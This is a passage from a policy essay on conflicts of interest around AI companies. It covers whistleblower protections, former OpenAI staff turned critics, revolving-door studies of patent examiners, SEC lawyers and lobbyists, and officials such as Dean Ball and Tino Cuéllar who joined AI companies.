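The law now addresses some of the problems that the signatories described. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to prevent certain staff from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Even if no law has been broken, staff can report the danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protections apply only to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and they do not cover disclosures to journalists.

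Anthropic's listing is also relevant because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed American companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The Act could help an employee who believed the company had lied to investors about safety, but not one worried about a danger the company had described honestly.

British law is broader. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a danger to someone's health or safety, and it voids contract terms that would prevent a protected disclosure. The conditions are stricter for disclosures to the press than for those to an employer or regulator. None of these laws gives former staff a general right to publish what they learned at work, so confidentiality still limits most policy researchers who once worked at a company.

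### Kokotajlo and Brundage after OpenAI

Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI and recommends policy. Its website lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and an unnamed "major individual donor" as main sources of money. The site gives Kokotajlo's history at OpenAI but does not mention whether he or his colleagues own shares in AI companies.

He risked his shares to stay free to criticise OpenAI, and he has since done so. In August 2024 he told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term risks had left within several months. If he still owns OpenAI shares, such criticism could cost him money. He also stands to gain from it, because a forecaster known for warnings looks better when others take the danger seriously.

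Miles Brundage left OpenAI on friendlier terms in October 2024, after more than six years there. Most recently, he had advised its leaders on how ready they were for human-level AI. He explained his decision in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company, but they had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and wrote that people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He added that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for human-level AI.

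OpenAI offered Brundage's next project funding, early access to models and free credits for using them, and promised not to review the project's work before publication. Brundage disclosed the offer and wrote that he had not decided whether to accept it, since doing so might compromise his independence or appear to. Five months later, he publicly accused the company of "rewriting history" about how it had released GPT-2 in 2019 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He worked there at the time of the release, so he could dispute the company's account from experience.

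Brundage went on to co-found the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that wants outside auditors to check AI companies' safety claims. It had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage named eight funders and said several current and former employees of AI companies had also donated. None of those employees was an executive, and no donor provided most of the funding. Five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had offered credits for using their models.

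This is much more than many think tanks disclose, and it lets readers look for conflicts of interest themselves. One of the funders, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance and writes safety standards, so it could profit if auditing became common. Brundage doesn't say in either of his posts whether he owns OpenAI shares, which would be useful to know because he proposes rules for the company.

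### Informed critics or people with ties

Former employees know things that are hard to learn elsewhere. Brundage's team at OpenAI started the company's programme of outside safety testing, and he told Kahn that working there had taught him how much companies write their own rules. His case for auditing draws on this experience, but readers can judge it without trusting him, because he and his co-authors give their reasons and compare AI with other industries. A claim about what happened inside a company, such as Kokotajlo's count of departures, depends much more on trust in the speaker.

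Brundage and AVERI also have ties to OpenAI. Brundage thanked both Altman and Kwon for comments on drafts of his farewell post, and Dean Ball, one of AVERI's advisers at its launch, joined OpenAI five months later. Critics can also have ties to a competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that 12 former OpenAI employees asked a court in April 2025 to hear their view that the company had betrayed its nonprofit mission. One of them, Todor Markov, was working at Anthropic at the time. His job gave him a possible reason to welcome bad news about OpenAI, though it doesn't make the group's argument wrong.

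Money alone doesn't reliably predict what people will say. Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement even though he expected to lose a fortune by refusing, and Coxon left two months before vesting. Current employees also challenge their companies. Inc. (2026) reported that in May 2026 OpenAI staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about the company's relationship with Leading the Future, a political fundraising network. OpenAI responded that its co-founder Greg Brockman had donated in a personal capacity and that the company did not control the network.

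These cases leave out anyone who stayed silent to keep their shares. The 2024 reversal, when OpenAI released people from their non-disparagement agreements, offers a rough test. If the agreements had been suppressing criticism, we would expect more of it afterwards. The right-to-warn letter followed within two weeks and the court filing within a year, which fits, but the publicity around the exit agreements may have encouraged people to speak regardless of what they had signed.

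How a reader discounts someone's statements should depend on the kind of tie that person has to a company. If the person owns shares in it, a reader has reason to check whether they are easier on that company than on its rivals. Friendship is more likely to soften criticism of particular people. Confidentiality agreements mostly make criticism vague, so a vague warning from a former insider is not by itself a sign of weak evidence or divided loyalty.

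Disclosure is most helpful for financial interests, though even a full list of shareholdings cannot show whether they changed anyone's opinion. A useful statement would give the company, the rough size of the holding and whether the owner can sell it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further for auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposing mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing.

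Friendships are harder to disclose than financial ties. The *Editorial standards and ethics* of Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, ban staff from owning shares in the companies they cover and require them to disclose financial and romantic ties, but explicitly exempt friendships from disclosure. In a field this small, a rule that included friendships might produce a list too long to be useful. Secrecy terms can prevent disclosure altogether. Under OpenAI's old terms, a former employee who told readers about the non-disparagement agreement would have broken it.

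## Whether the prospect of a company job changes decisions in office

An official who owns no shares and has never worked for an AI company can still have a financial interest in one, because the company might hire them later. The official can't sell this interest or know its value, since an offer may never come. Whether it affects their decisions depends on what future employers reward. Economists have studied this question in other parts of government whose staff often leave for the firms they deal with.

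### A simple model

Suppose an official earns *w* and could earn *W* at a company. The chance of an offer is *p(s)*, where *s* is how strict the official is with the company while in office. If the official would accept any offer, their expected annual pay is:

*w* + *p(s)* × (*W* − *w*)

In words, this is the government salary plus the pay gap multiplied by the chance of getting the job. Strictness changes only the chance.

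In an invented example, an official earns $200,000 and could earn $600,000 at an AI company, a gap of $400,000. If a harsh report on the company's model lowers the chance of a job offer from 10 to 8 per cent, the official loses $8,000 in expected annual pay. But the skill behind the report might impress the company. If the chance rises to 12 per cent instead, the official gains $8,000. The table also shows both cases with a gap of $2 million.

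| Effect of a harsh report on the chance of an offer | Pay gap of $400,000 | Pay gap of $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to 8% | Lose $8,000 a year | Lose $40,000 a year |
| Rises from 10% to 12% | Gain $8,000 a year | Gain $40,000 a year |

A larger pay gap strengthens the incentive but doesn't determine its direction. It may also affect more people. Suppose an official would give up as much as $20,000 a year to write an honest report. Losing $8,000 would not change what they write, but losing $40,000 might. Gaps of $2 million are plausible at frontier AI companies, which pay partly in shares.

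If companies stop hiring, the chance of an offer is close to zero whatever the official does, so both temptations should fade, and researchers can check whether they do. The model also treats strictness as a single quantity, although a real official could be strict with most companies and lenient with one.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The most detailed evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether to grant patents. Law firms file most of the applications and also hire many examiners. After two years an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000, while a newly qualified patent attorney can earn up to $160,000.

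In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018, last revised 2024), Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about a million patent decisions from late 2001 to 2015 to the examiner who made each one and the firm that filed the application. They used the patent office's public lists of licensed practitioners to find out which examiners later joined which firms. Examiners who left to become practitioners had handled about 7 per cent of the applications.

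Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at whether an examiner treated a future employer better than that examiner treated other firms, and better than other examiners treated the same firm. Just comparing these examiners with colleagues who stayed would not show much, because the leavers might be generous to everyone and the firms that hire them might file better applications. The office assigns applications almost at random within narrow technical units, so examiners couldn't pick easy cases from firms they liked. They did have a lot of freedom in deciding the cases they got. Supervisors must approve junior examiners' work, but they rarely check it closely.

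Examiners granted patents to their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often, depending on the statistical controls. This difference is large relative to the overall grant rate of about 63 per cent.

An examiner might approve a firm's applications and later apply for a job there simply because they admire its work. To test this explanation, Tabakovic and Wollmann excluded all applications from the firm that eventually hired the examiner and looked at other firms nearby. Examiners can't know which firm will have a vacancy, but they often know where they want to live, so those hoping for a job might favour several firms in the same area. Grant rates were still 5.0 percentage points higher for other firms in the hiring firm's postal code and 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere in the same city, which admiration for the hiring firm alone would not explain.

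The researchers also found that patent examiners who left the office tended to take jobs near their old college, and that while still in office they had granted more patents to firms near it. Examiners who stayed in government showed no such favouritism, although they presumably had just as much affection for their college towns. This suggests that loyalty to a place does not explain the favouritism.

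The results also changed with the job market, as the model predicts. Firms hired about three times as many examiners in good years such as 2005 as in bad years such as 2009. The advantage for future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth, compared with 7.4 points in weak years. In a 2018 column, *Revolving doors and regulatory capture*, Tabakovic and Wollmann wrote that the leniency disappeared in downturns, but in the revised paper it shrinks by only about half. The remaining half could come from examiners who expected hiring to recover, or from genuine regard for the firm that the controls missed.

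The leniency appears to have let weaker patents through. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later inventors, and citations are a common, if rough, measure of an invention's importance. Examiners also narrowed these patents less. They normally make applicants add about 65 words of qualification to the shortest main claim, but they required 11 to 14 fewer from future employers.

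The same examiners were otherwise good at their jobs. Patents granted by those who later left received 6 to 9 per cent more citations overall than patents granted by their colleagues. A ban on joining law firms might therefore have deprived the office of some of its better staff, and Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against treating their results as a case for a ban.

The financial stakes in any one decision were small. Moving from $104,000 to $160,000 is a gain of $56,000, so a favour that raised the chance of an offer by one percentage point would be worth $560 a year. The researchers doubt that examiners and firms made explicit deals, and think people avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for a job. They argued in a research brief for the Cato Institute that their results probably understate the problem in other agencies, because the pay gap is fairly narrow. That follows if money drives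 the behaviour, as in the model, but if the main cause is ordinary politeness towards a possible employer, a pay gap 40 times as large may not make the problem much worse.

### Securities lawyers who were tougher before they left

Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, similarly move to private law firms. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58 per cent were still at the SEC, 31 per cent had joined private law firms and the rest had gone elsewhere.

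The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. They did not use settlement as a measure because 93 per cent of cases settled.

SEC lawyers who later joined law firms won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but they were no more or less likely to have a criminal case alongside theirs or to charge the chief executive. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Lawyers whose new firm ranked at the 75th percentile for such work had won 28 per cent more in damages than those whose new firm did a middling amount of it. They were also about 7 per cent more likely to have had a criminal case alongside theirs and to have charged the chief executive.

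These firms have the most use for someone who knows how the SEC fights a case, so the finding fits the idea that lawyers work hard to show their skill. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the best lawyers win more and get the best offers. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for experience and attendance at an Ivy League law school, and the result held. They also note that talented lawyers presumably left for other kinds of firm too, yet only those who left for SEC specialists had been tougher in office.

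Some findings suggest leniency. Among lawyers who went to specialist firms, those based in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, had weaker results on some measures, as did those who joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff. Such firms may have been paying for contacts more than for courtroom skill.

The bigger gap in the evidence is the cases that the SEC never brought. The SEC doesn't name companies that it investigated but took no action against, so the data would miss a lawyer who dropped an investigation as a favour to a future employer's client. The researchers tried to get around this by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which are harder to drop quietly. A lawyer doing a favour in one of these cases would have had to do it later, by bringing milder charges, and the researchers found no sign of that. However, a later study found that SEC lawyers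 filed more cases once stricter limits on their next job applied, which suggests they may have been holding back before.

deHaan and colleagues also checked lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms. In this smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, they found no systematic difference in how tough these lawyers were. This is some reassurance about hiring company researchers into government, although the lawyers had usually come from firms that advise companies, not from the companies themselves.

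### How both findings can be right

Tabakovic and Wollmann compared one examiner's treatment of different firms, while deHaan and colleagues mostly compared lawyers with one another. An official can be tougher than most colleagues and still go easy on one favoured firm. There is a hint of this in the patent data, where examiners who left did better work overall but worse work on applications from their future employers. Elisabeth Kempf found much the same among credit analysts, who rate how safe investments are. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, analysts who left for investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues, even though analysts tend to favour future employers in their ratings.

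Employers in the two fields also had different interests. Law firms that file patent applications want the patents granted, while firms that defend companies against the SEC don't pay their clients' penalties and probably get more work when the regulator is tough. Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that these defense firms may hire tough prosecutors because court cases show who is talented, or because the firms would rather not face those prosecutors again.

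An examiner can also show skill without refusing the patent. In their Cato Institute brief, Tabakovic and Wollmann compare this to an academic reviewer who describes a paper's weaknesses in a sophisticated way and then dismisses them. A trial lawyer would find it harder to impress anyone with a case that ends in a small penalty.

It therefore matters whether an official's likely employer would benefit from a lenient decision, and whether the official can be lenient and still look competent.

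### Agency heads and recent studies of job moves

Most of this research concerns junior or mid-level staff, but *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) examines the people who ran 50 US federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Agencies took 53 per cent more enforcement actions a year under heads who had moved between government and business, and the penalties were several times larger. Rules issued under these heads were also more likely to be unusually complex, which may reflect thoroughness or an interest in later jobs advising on them.

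The study is weaker evidence about whether the prospect of a job in business affects enforcement. It appears to group agency heads who came from business with those who went there afterwards, so earlier business experience might explain the stricter enforcement. Presidents also choose agency heads, and may appoint people with business backgrounds to agencies when there is more enforcement to do.

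Researchers haven't settled whether the prospect of a company job changes officials' decisions. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the research on SEC staff inconclusive. Duchin and Wang said the same of the wider literature. They list studies that found that state insurance commissioners who later joined private companies were lenient, and that German firms faced fewer enforcement actions if they had appointed serving regulators to their boards. They also cite contrary evidence that more bank regulators leave for private jobs when enforcement is intense.

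Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo studied 6,430 directors and senior executives at America's largest listed companies, and summarised their findings on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in October 2025. They found that 495 had worked in government, but only 128 had joined a company in the sector they had worked on as officials. The others would have had less opportunity to favour their future employer. Numbers also varied widely by agency, with 65 people from the Federal Reserve, 13 from the SEC, and few or none from the Federal Trade Commission. They argue that rules on job moves should vary by agency too. The study counts moves and doesn't measure behaviour in office, so it doesn't settle the disagreement between the patent and SEC studies.

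### Interviews with AI policy experts

Researchers studying this question in AI have mostly had to ask people what they have seen. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 about how companies influence American AI policy. Two were with current or former congressional staff. The others, including four in Europe, were with academics, researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

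Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then showed a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Interviewees could add other channels. Two researchers separately classified the answers, and two more settled any disagreements.

Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss and how they frame it, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in nine. Influence through the media came up in seven, as did the social or technical status of industry figures.

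Some experts said the revolving door wasn't yet a major issue in AI policy. Others expected it to become one when regulations took effect, because a company's fortunes might then depend on how an agency interpreted a single line of law. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were both outside the industry and unlikely to join it later. Another thought that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" for their contacts.

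The examples that Wei and colleagues report mostly concern what officials did after leaving government, such as congressional staff who became lobbyists. None shows an official treating a company leniently in the hope of a job there. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about how much influence companies had.

These were experts' impressions, and the figures count the interviews in which a channel came up, not how much it changed policy. The researchers recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts, and showing everyone the same table may have prompted some answers. Outside experts are likely to notice agenda-setting because it happens in public at hearings and events, but they would find it much harder to see a favour done for a future employer. The interviews took place before the American and British institutes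 had done most of their testing.

A larger study published in June 2026 has a similar limit. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 ways that AI companies might capture regulation and searched 100 news articles for them. They found 249 instances, most often attempts to shape public debate or to avoid or stretch existing laws. They describe capture as an emergency but say the study doesn't measure how much of it occurs. Journalists rarely learn why an official made a routine decision, so news articles are a poor place to look for the influence of job prospects.

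### Do the findings apply to AI testers?

People who test AI models for CAISI or UK AISI produce findings, and someone else decides what to do about them. Unlike patent examiners and SEC lawyers, they seldom grant licences or impose fines. A tester therefore has less to offer a future employer than an examiner who can grant a patent almost alone.

Finding flaws is also a skill that AI companies pay for. If a government tester discovers how to get past a model's safeguards before release, the company can fix the problem and avoid a scandal. A record of such discoveries should make a tester more attractive to employers, so this part of the job resembles work at the SEC more than work at the patent office. The incentive may change once the tester has found a flaw, because the company would like to know everything in private but may not want the public to read that the flaw is severe. A tester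 could please the company by searching thoroughly and then describing the result in mild terms, much as a patent examiner can show expertise and still grant the patent.

Only a few companies build frontier models, which could make a tester more or less cautious about offending them. Company staff are likely to know the testers by name and remember who was difficult. A tester who offends two or three companies may have offended a large share of potential employers. But these companies are rivals, and one may want to hire a tester who embarrassed another. Testers can also go to auditing groups and research organisations, which have more reason to value strict testers.

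The evidence is harder to interpret because access is voluntary. A mild report might reflect the institute's need to keep that access rather than anyone's career prospects. Comparing staff who left with those who stayed would not reveal this pressure, because it affects both groups.

The patent study's methods would be hard to repeat in AI. Its test of neighbouring firms worked because it covered about a million decisions and hundreds of possible employers across many cities. If AI testers passed 63 per cent of models overall but 73 per cent of those from their future employers, a gap about as large as the one in the patent study, researchers would need around 340 decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A testing body that examines a few dozen models a year would take decades to reach that number, particularly since only a few of its staff would leave for any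 one company. Favouritism as strong as the patent examiners' could therefore go unnoticed in AI testing for a long time.

### Which AI decisions leave room for favours

Testers have some discretion even without legal powers. They choose which dangers to look for, how long to look and how to describe what they find. Their managers decide what to publish. Colleagues can repeat a test and challenge its result, but it is harder for them to challenge a decision not to run one.

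More senior officials can help or harm a company much more. Decisions such as the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 can be worth billions of dollars, and the officials involved may have correspondingly lucrative job offers. But rivals, reporters and Congress can see what these officials decide. The officials also answer to a president who can dismiss them immediately, which is likely to matter more to them than a job they might get in two years. An official who ruled alone on routine applications to export AI chips would be closer to a patent examiner, making many decisions about named firms with little public attention.

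Officials who want to do a company a quiet favour may have their best opportunity when drafting rules. Laws and regulations on AI often apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, so a small change to that threshold can exempt a company without naming it. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described industry attempts to raise such a threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Few people can judge whether a threshold is sensible, and the dominant companies that supply this expertise have interests of their own, as *Law Proofing the Future* points out.

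Someone who drafts such a rule and later joins a company it exempted may have chosen the threshold to help that company, or because they believed it was right. The patent researchers could tell these explanations apart because each examiner had decided many similar cases. A drafter may write only one such rule in a career, and usually with other people, so a later job offer is very weak evidence of why the rule turned out as it did.

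## Officials who join AI companies and what the companies gain

More than 100 senior officials from the Biden administration had gone to work in the AI industry by August 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). OpenAI had hired 22 of them, more than any other employer. Anthropic had 14, Meta nine, and Palantir, which sells data software to governments, had three.

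### What the counts cover

The Revolving Door Project campaigns against corporate influence on the US government. For its list, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), its staff searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now worked for an AI company or sat on the board of one. They judged seniority from job titles and duties, then checked careers against professional biographies and government records.

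The list uses a broad definition of the AI industry that includes chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI, as well as companies that build AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic account for only about a third of the names, so the headline figure is much weaker evidence about frontier AI companies than it seems.

The group says openly that it wants a future Democratic administration to keep these people out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. This aim explains why the list covers only one administration, but it doesn't make the names wrong, and the group invites corrections. The list leaves out Dean Ball and Dan Driscoll, who both joined OpenAI after serving under Trump, and foreign politicians such as Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister who became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft.

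A bigger limitation is that the group doesn't say how many senior Biden officials there were. If there were 1,000, then 100 would be 10 per cent of them, compared with 2.5 per cent if there were 4,000. Even if we knew the total, we would need to know how many went to banks, law firms or universities before concluding that AI companies hire an unusual share.

The Revolving Door Project accepts that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out career officials who had planned to stay in government. But it argues that well-qualified people can find other work, so their choice to help AI companies gain political power is revealing. Only some of the jobs on the list fit that description, however, since it includes product managers as well as lobbyists.

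In *A foot out the door* (2023), Bolton and McCrain followed more than 15,000 policy officials, including political appointees and career staff, from the George W. Bush and Obama administrations. By matching personnel records with lobbying reports, they found that 692 became registered lobbyists, about 6.5 per cent of those who left government. At the Office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates trade agreements, the share was about 19 per cent. The true figures may be a little higher, because some former officials fail to state their old jobs on the reports.

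This percentage can't replace the one missing from the AI list, because American law requires people to register as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time lobbying. Someone who sells AI models to a government department may never need to register. But the percentage does show that most officials who leave don't become lobbyists, and that the share who do varies greatly between agencies.

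Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, a smaller study that deals more directly with AI, examined 27 former chief AI officers, who had overseen federal agencies' use of the technology. It found that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers. Travis Hoppe, for instance, became the first chief AI officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention after years of government data work, and now has the same title at the company GroundVue, according to GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*. Greg Barbaccia, the federal government's chief information officer, went back to a former employer, Palantir, as Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026) reported in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*.

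If people like these would have had similar jobs anyway, their time in office may have added less to their market value than a list of moves suggests. But chief AI officers mostly manage technology inside an agency, so the Brookings finding may not hold for officials who wrote AI policy or negotiated with the companies.

### Procedure, access and credibility

A company that hires an official may want their knowledge of how government works, their access to former colleagues, or a reputation that makes outsiders trust the company more, and most hires bring a mixture of these.

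Former officials bring knowledge of procedure, such as which office must approve a contract, what evidence it will require, and how late a draft rule can still change. OpenAI hired Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz from the Commerce Department office that funded American chip manufacturing, where Dwyer had worked on a $39 billion investment portfolio. Joel Meyer, who helped set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force, now runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. A company could learn much of what these officials know from published rules and its own mistakes, but it would take longer.

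A former official's knowledge can help the public if it leads a company to follow the rules properly or sell an agency something that works. It can also help a company find gaps in the rules. Bolton and McCrain found that officials with more experience, technical expertise and seniority were more likely to become lobbyists, which suggests that clients value what they know. However, experienced and senior people also tend to know more colleagues, so the finding doesn't show whether clients were paying for knowledge or connections.

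A former official's access loses value when their former colleagues leave office. Most of Biden's political appointees left when Trump returned to office, so the 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI probably have few senior contacts in the current administration, though they may still know career staff. Companies can get access to the current government through other people. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's outside lobbyists included Ballard Partners, a firm with ties to Trump. In September, OpenAI hired staff with Republican and Democratic backgrounds to work on state policy (Curi 2026, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*).

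The Revolving Door Project believes AI companies are also preparing for the next Democratic administration. That would explain why they want Biden's officials while Republicans are in power, but they may also need people who understand export controls or defence contracts. The number of former officials a company hires is a poor guide to how much it lobbies. Anthropic had hired fewer from the Biden administration than OpenAI, yet it spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million.

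Credibility is the most visible of the three benefits and the hardest to measure. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, to its board and its new Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) noted that the company was trying to convince sceptics that it took safety seriously. Responsible Statecraft's critical article *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door* described the committee as an apparent attempt to repair OpenAI's reputation after several safety-minded leaders had left. Nakasone also knew a great deal about cybersecurity, which a company with valuable models to protect would want regardless of public opinion.

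### How much access is worth

Economists have tried to separate access from knowledge by tracking what happens to lobbyists when a contact leaves office. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied former congressional staff who worked for private lobbying firms between 1998 and 2008. It combined records of which politicians the lobbyists had once worked for with reports the firms had to file every six months, which listed what each client paid and which lobbyists did the work.

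Their model, slightly simplified, is:

log revenue = *a* + *b* × *P* + *t*

*P* is the number of the lobbyist's former bosses who are still in Congress, which is rarely more than one. *a* is the lobbyist's usual revenue, which reflects lasting qualities such as talent. *t* covers changes that affect all lobbyists with ties to the same party and chamber. It is needed because an election that removes a senator may also end the party's majority, which would hurt many lobbyists at once. The researchers wanted to estimate *b*, the value of having a former boss in office.

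Lobbyists who had worked in a senator's office lost an average of 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left. The drop came within six months, and revenue did not recover. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. This was not an equal cut in pay, since they credited each lobbyist with the full value of every contract, including contracts shared with colleagues.

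Lost knowledge can't explain such a sudden fall in revenue. Revenue had not been falling before the senators left, and an early version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), found the same drop after a small number of unexpected departures. Both findings are evidence against the idea that weak senators employ weak staff and the two decline together.

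The losses also depended on the politician's power. They were substantial for lobbyists tied to a politician who had sat on one of the main tax and spending committees, and too small to detect for those tied to other members. Having worked for a member of the House of Representatives, where each member has less power than a senator, brought a lobbyist about 8 per cent in extra revenue, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

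The Senate result is based on 88 lobbyists, who kept about three-quarters of their revenue. Some of what they kept presumably came from expertise, and some may have come from other contacts in Congress, since the study counted only former bosses.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied what lobbyists did when politicians changed committees. Suppose a lobbyist works on drug prices and has ties to a senator who moves from the health committee to the defence committee. A lobbyist who mainly sells expertise should keep working on drug prices, while one who mainly sells access should follow the senator into defence. The study found that lobbyists did follow the politicians they knew. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers identified these ties from lobbyists' campaign donations.

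*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* also found a group of experts whom even politicians from the opposing party listened to, which is hard to explain by friendship. According to its abstract, lobbyists could earn more from either expertise or connections, but the extra pay for connections was more consistent. In the earlier version of the paper, the extra pay for connections was also considerably larger for lobbyists with ties to many politicians.

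Both studies concern Congress, and neither shows that access changed a law. Clients may pay for meetings that achieve nothing. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also excluded lobbyists employed directly by a company, because there was no good way to measure what each one earned for it. Many former officials at AI companies are employed this way. Bolton and McCrain add that people who choose lobbying differ from those who don't, so the value of connections among lobbyists may not apply to other officials. For example, an engineer who leaves CAISI for a company's safety team makes a very different move from a senator's aide who becomes a lobbyist.

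### Dean Ball

Dean Ball went from think tanks to the White House, back to a think tank and then to OpenAI between April 2025 and July 2026. He was a senior adviser on AI in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, published in the summer of 2025. He left shortly afterwards and became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. In March 2026 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also made him a visiting fellow.

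OpenAI announced in June that Ball would start on 6 July as head of a new team called Strategic Futures, reporting to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. The team studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and the relationship between AI companies, governments and society (Dina, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, 2026). Ball said its purpose was to help the company's leaders "shape frontier AI policy" (Republic World, *Who Is Dean Ball?*). He said the work would include proposals for legislation and internal rules for OpenAI, and that his team would work with the staff who prepare for severe risks (*OpenAI taps Trump's former AI adviser*, 2026).

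There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job at OpenAI influenced Ball while he was writing the Action Plan, though the question is reasonable because the plan affected the company. He started at OpenAI nearly a year after leaving the White House, and a national plan that helps AI companies in general would also help OpenAI's rivals. His current writing raises a more immediate conflict. Ball is keeping his fellowship at the Foundation for American Innovation, so he could publish on AI law as a think tank scholar while working for a company that the law would affect. He has been open about holding both positions, so readers can at least take them into account.

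Ball's earlier writing can help show whether working at OpenAI has changed his views. In his April 2025 paper, he opposed a central government regulator for frontier AI. He proposed that government authorise private bodies to certify developers who opted in, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. That arrangement could suit OpenAI very well. If he defends it now, selection is the best explanation, because he wrote the paper long before he took the job.

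Opinions that could hurt OpenAI's interests would be better evidence of whether Ball's views had changed. In January 2026 he was advising AVERI, Miles Brundage's think tank on outside audits. If he later argued that companies should check themselves, he would seem to have changed his position, although new evidence might have persuaded him. If he pressed for audits that OpenAI opposed, that would suggest the move had not changed his views.

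The work described in the announcement of his new job could lead Strategic Futures to recommend either more regulation or less. The comparison therefore supports selection, rather than a change of mind, on the question of a central regulator, but leaves open whether the job has changed his views on anything else. If he thought OpenAI was making a mistake and told only Kwon, outsiders couldn't tell that he disagreed.

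### Tino Cuéllar

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust on 21 January 2026, while he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank (Anthropic, 2026, *Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar appointed to Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust*). He has also been a justice of the Supreme Court of California, a Stanford professor and an official in three presidential administrations. With the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, he co-led a working group that advised California on frontier AI.

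Later in 2026 he left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy, international engagement and relations with governments worldwide.

His California work raises a possible conflict because Anthropic has to follow the state's rules for frontier developers. California's transparency law took effect the same month he joined the Trust. But he was appointed after the working group had given its advice, and the Trust gave him no financial stake in the company. There is no evidence that Anthropic had discussed a position with him while he was advising the state.

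The move from the Trust to management raises a harder problem, because trustees elect a majority of the directors, who supervise the executives. A trustee who hopes to become an executive has a reason to choose directors the current executives like, or to avoid awkward questions. This is the job-offer model from the previous section applied inside a company. Barring trustees from owning shares doesn't remove this incentive, because the reward would be a future salary.

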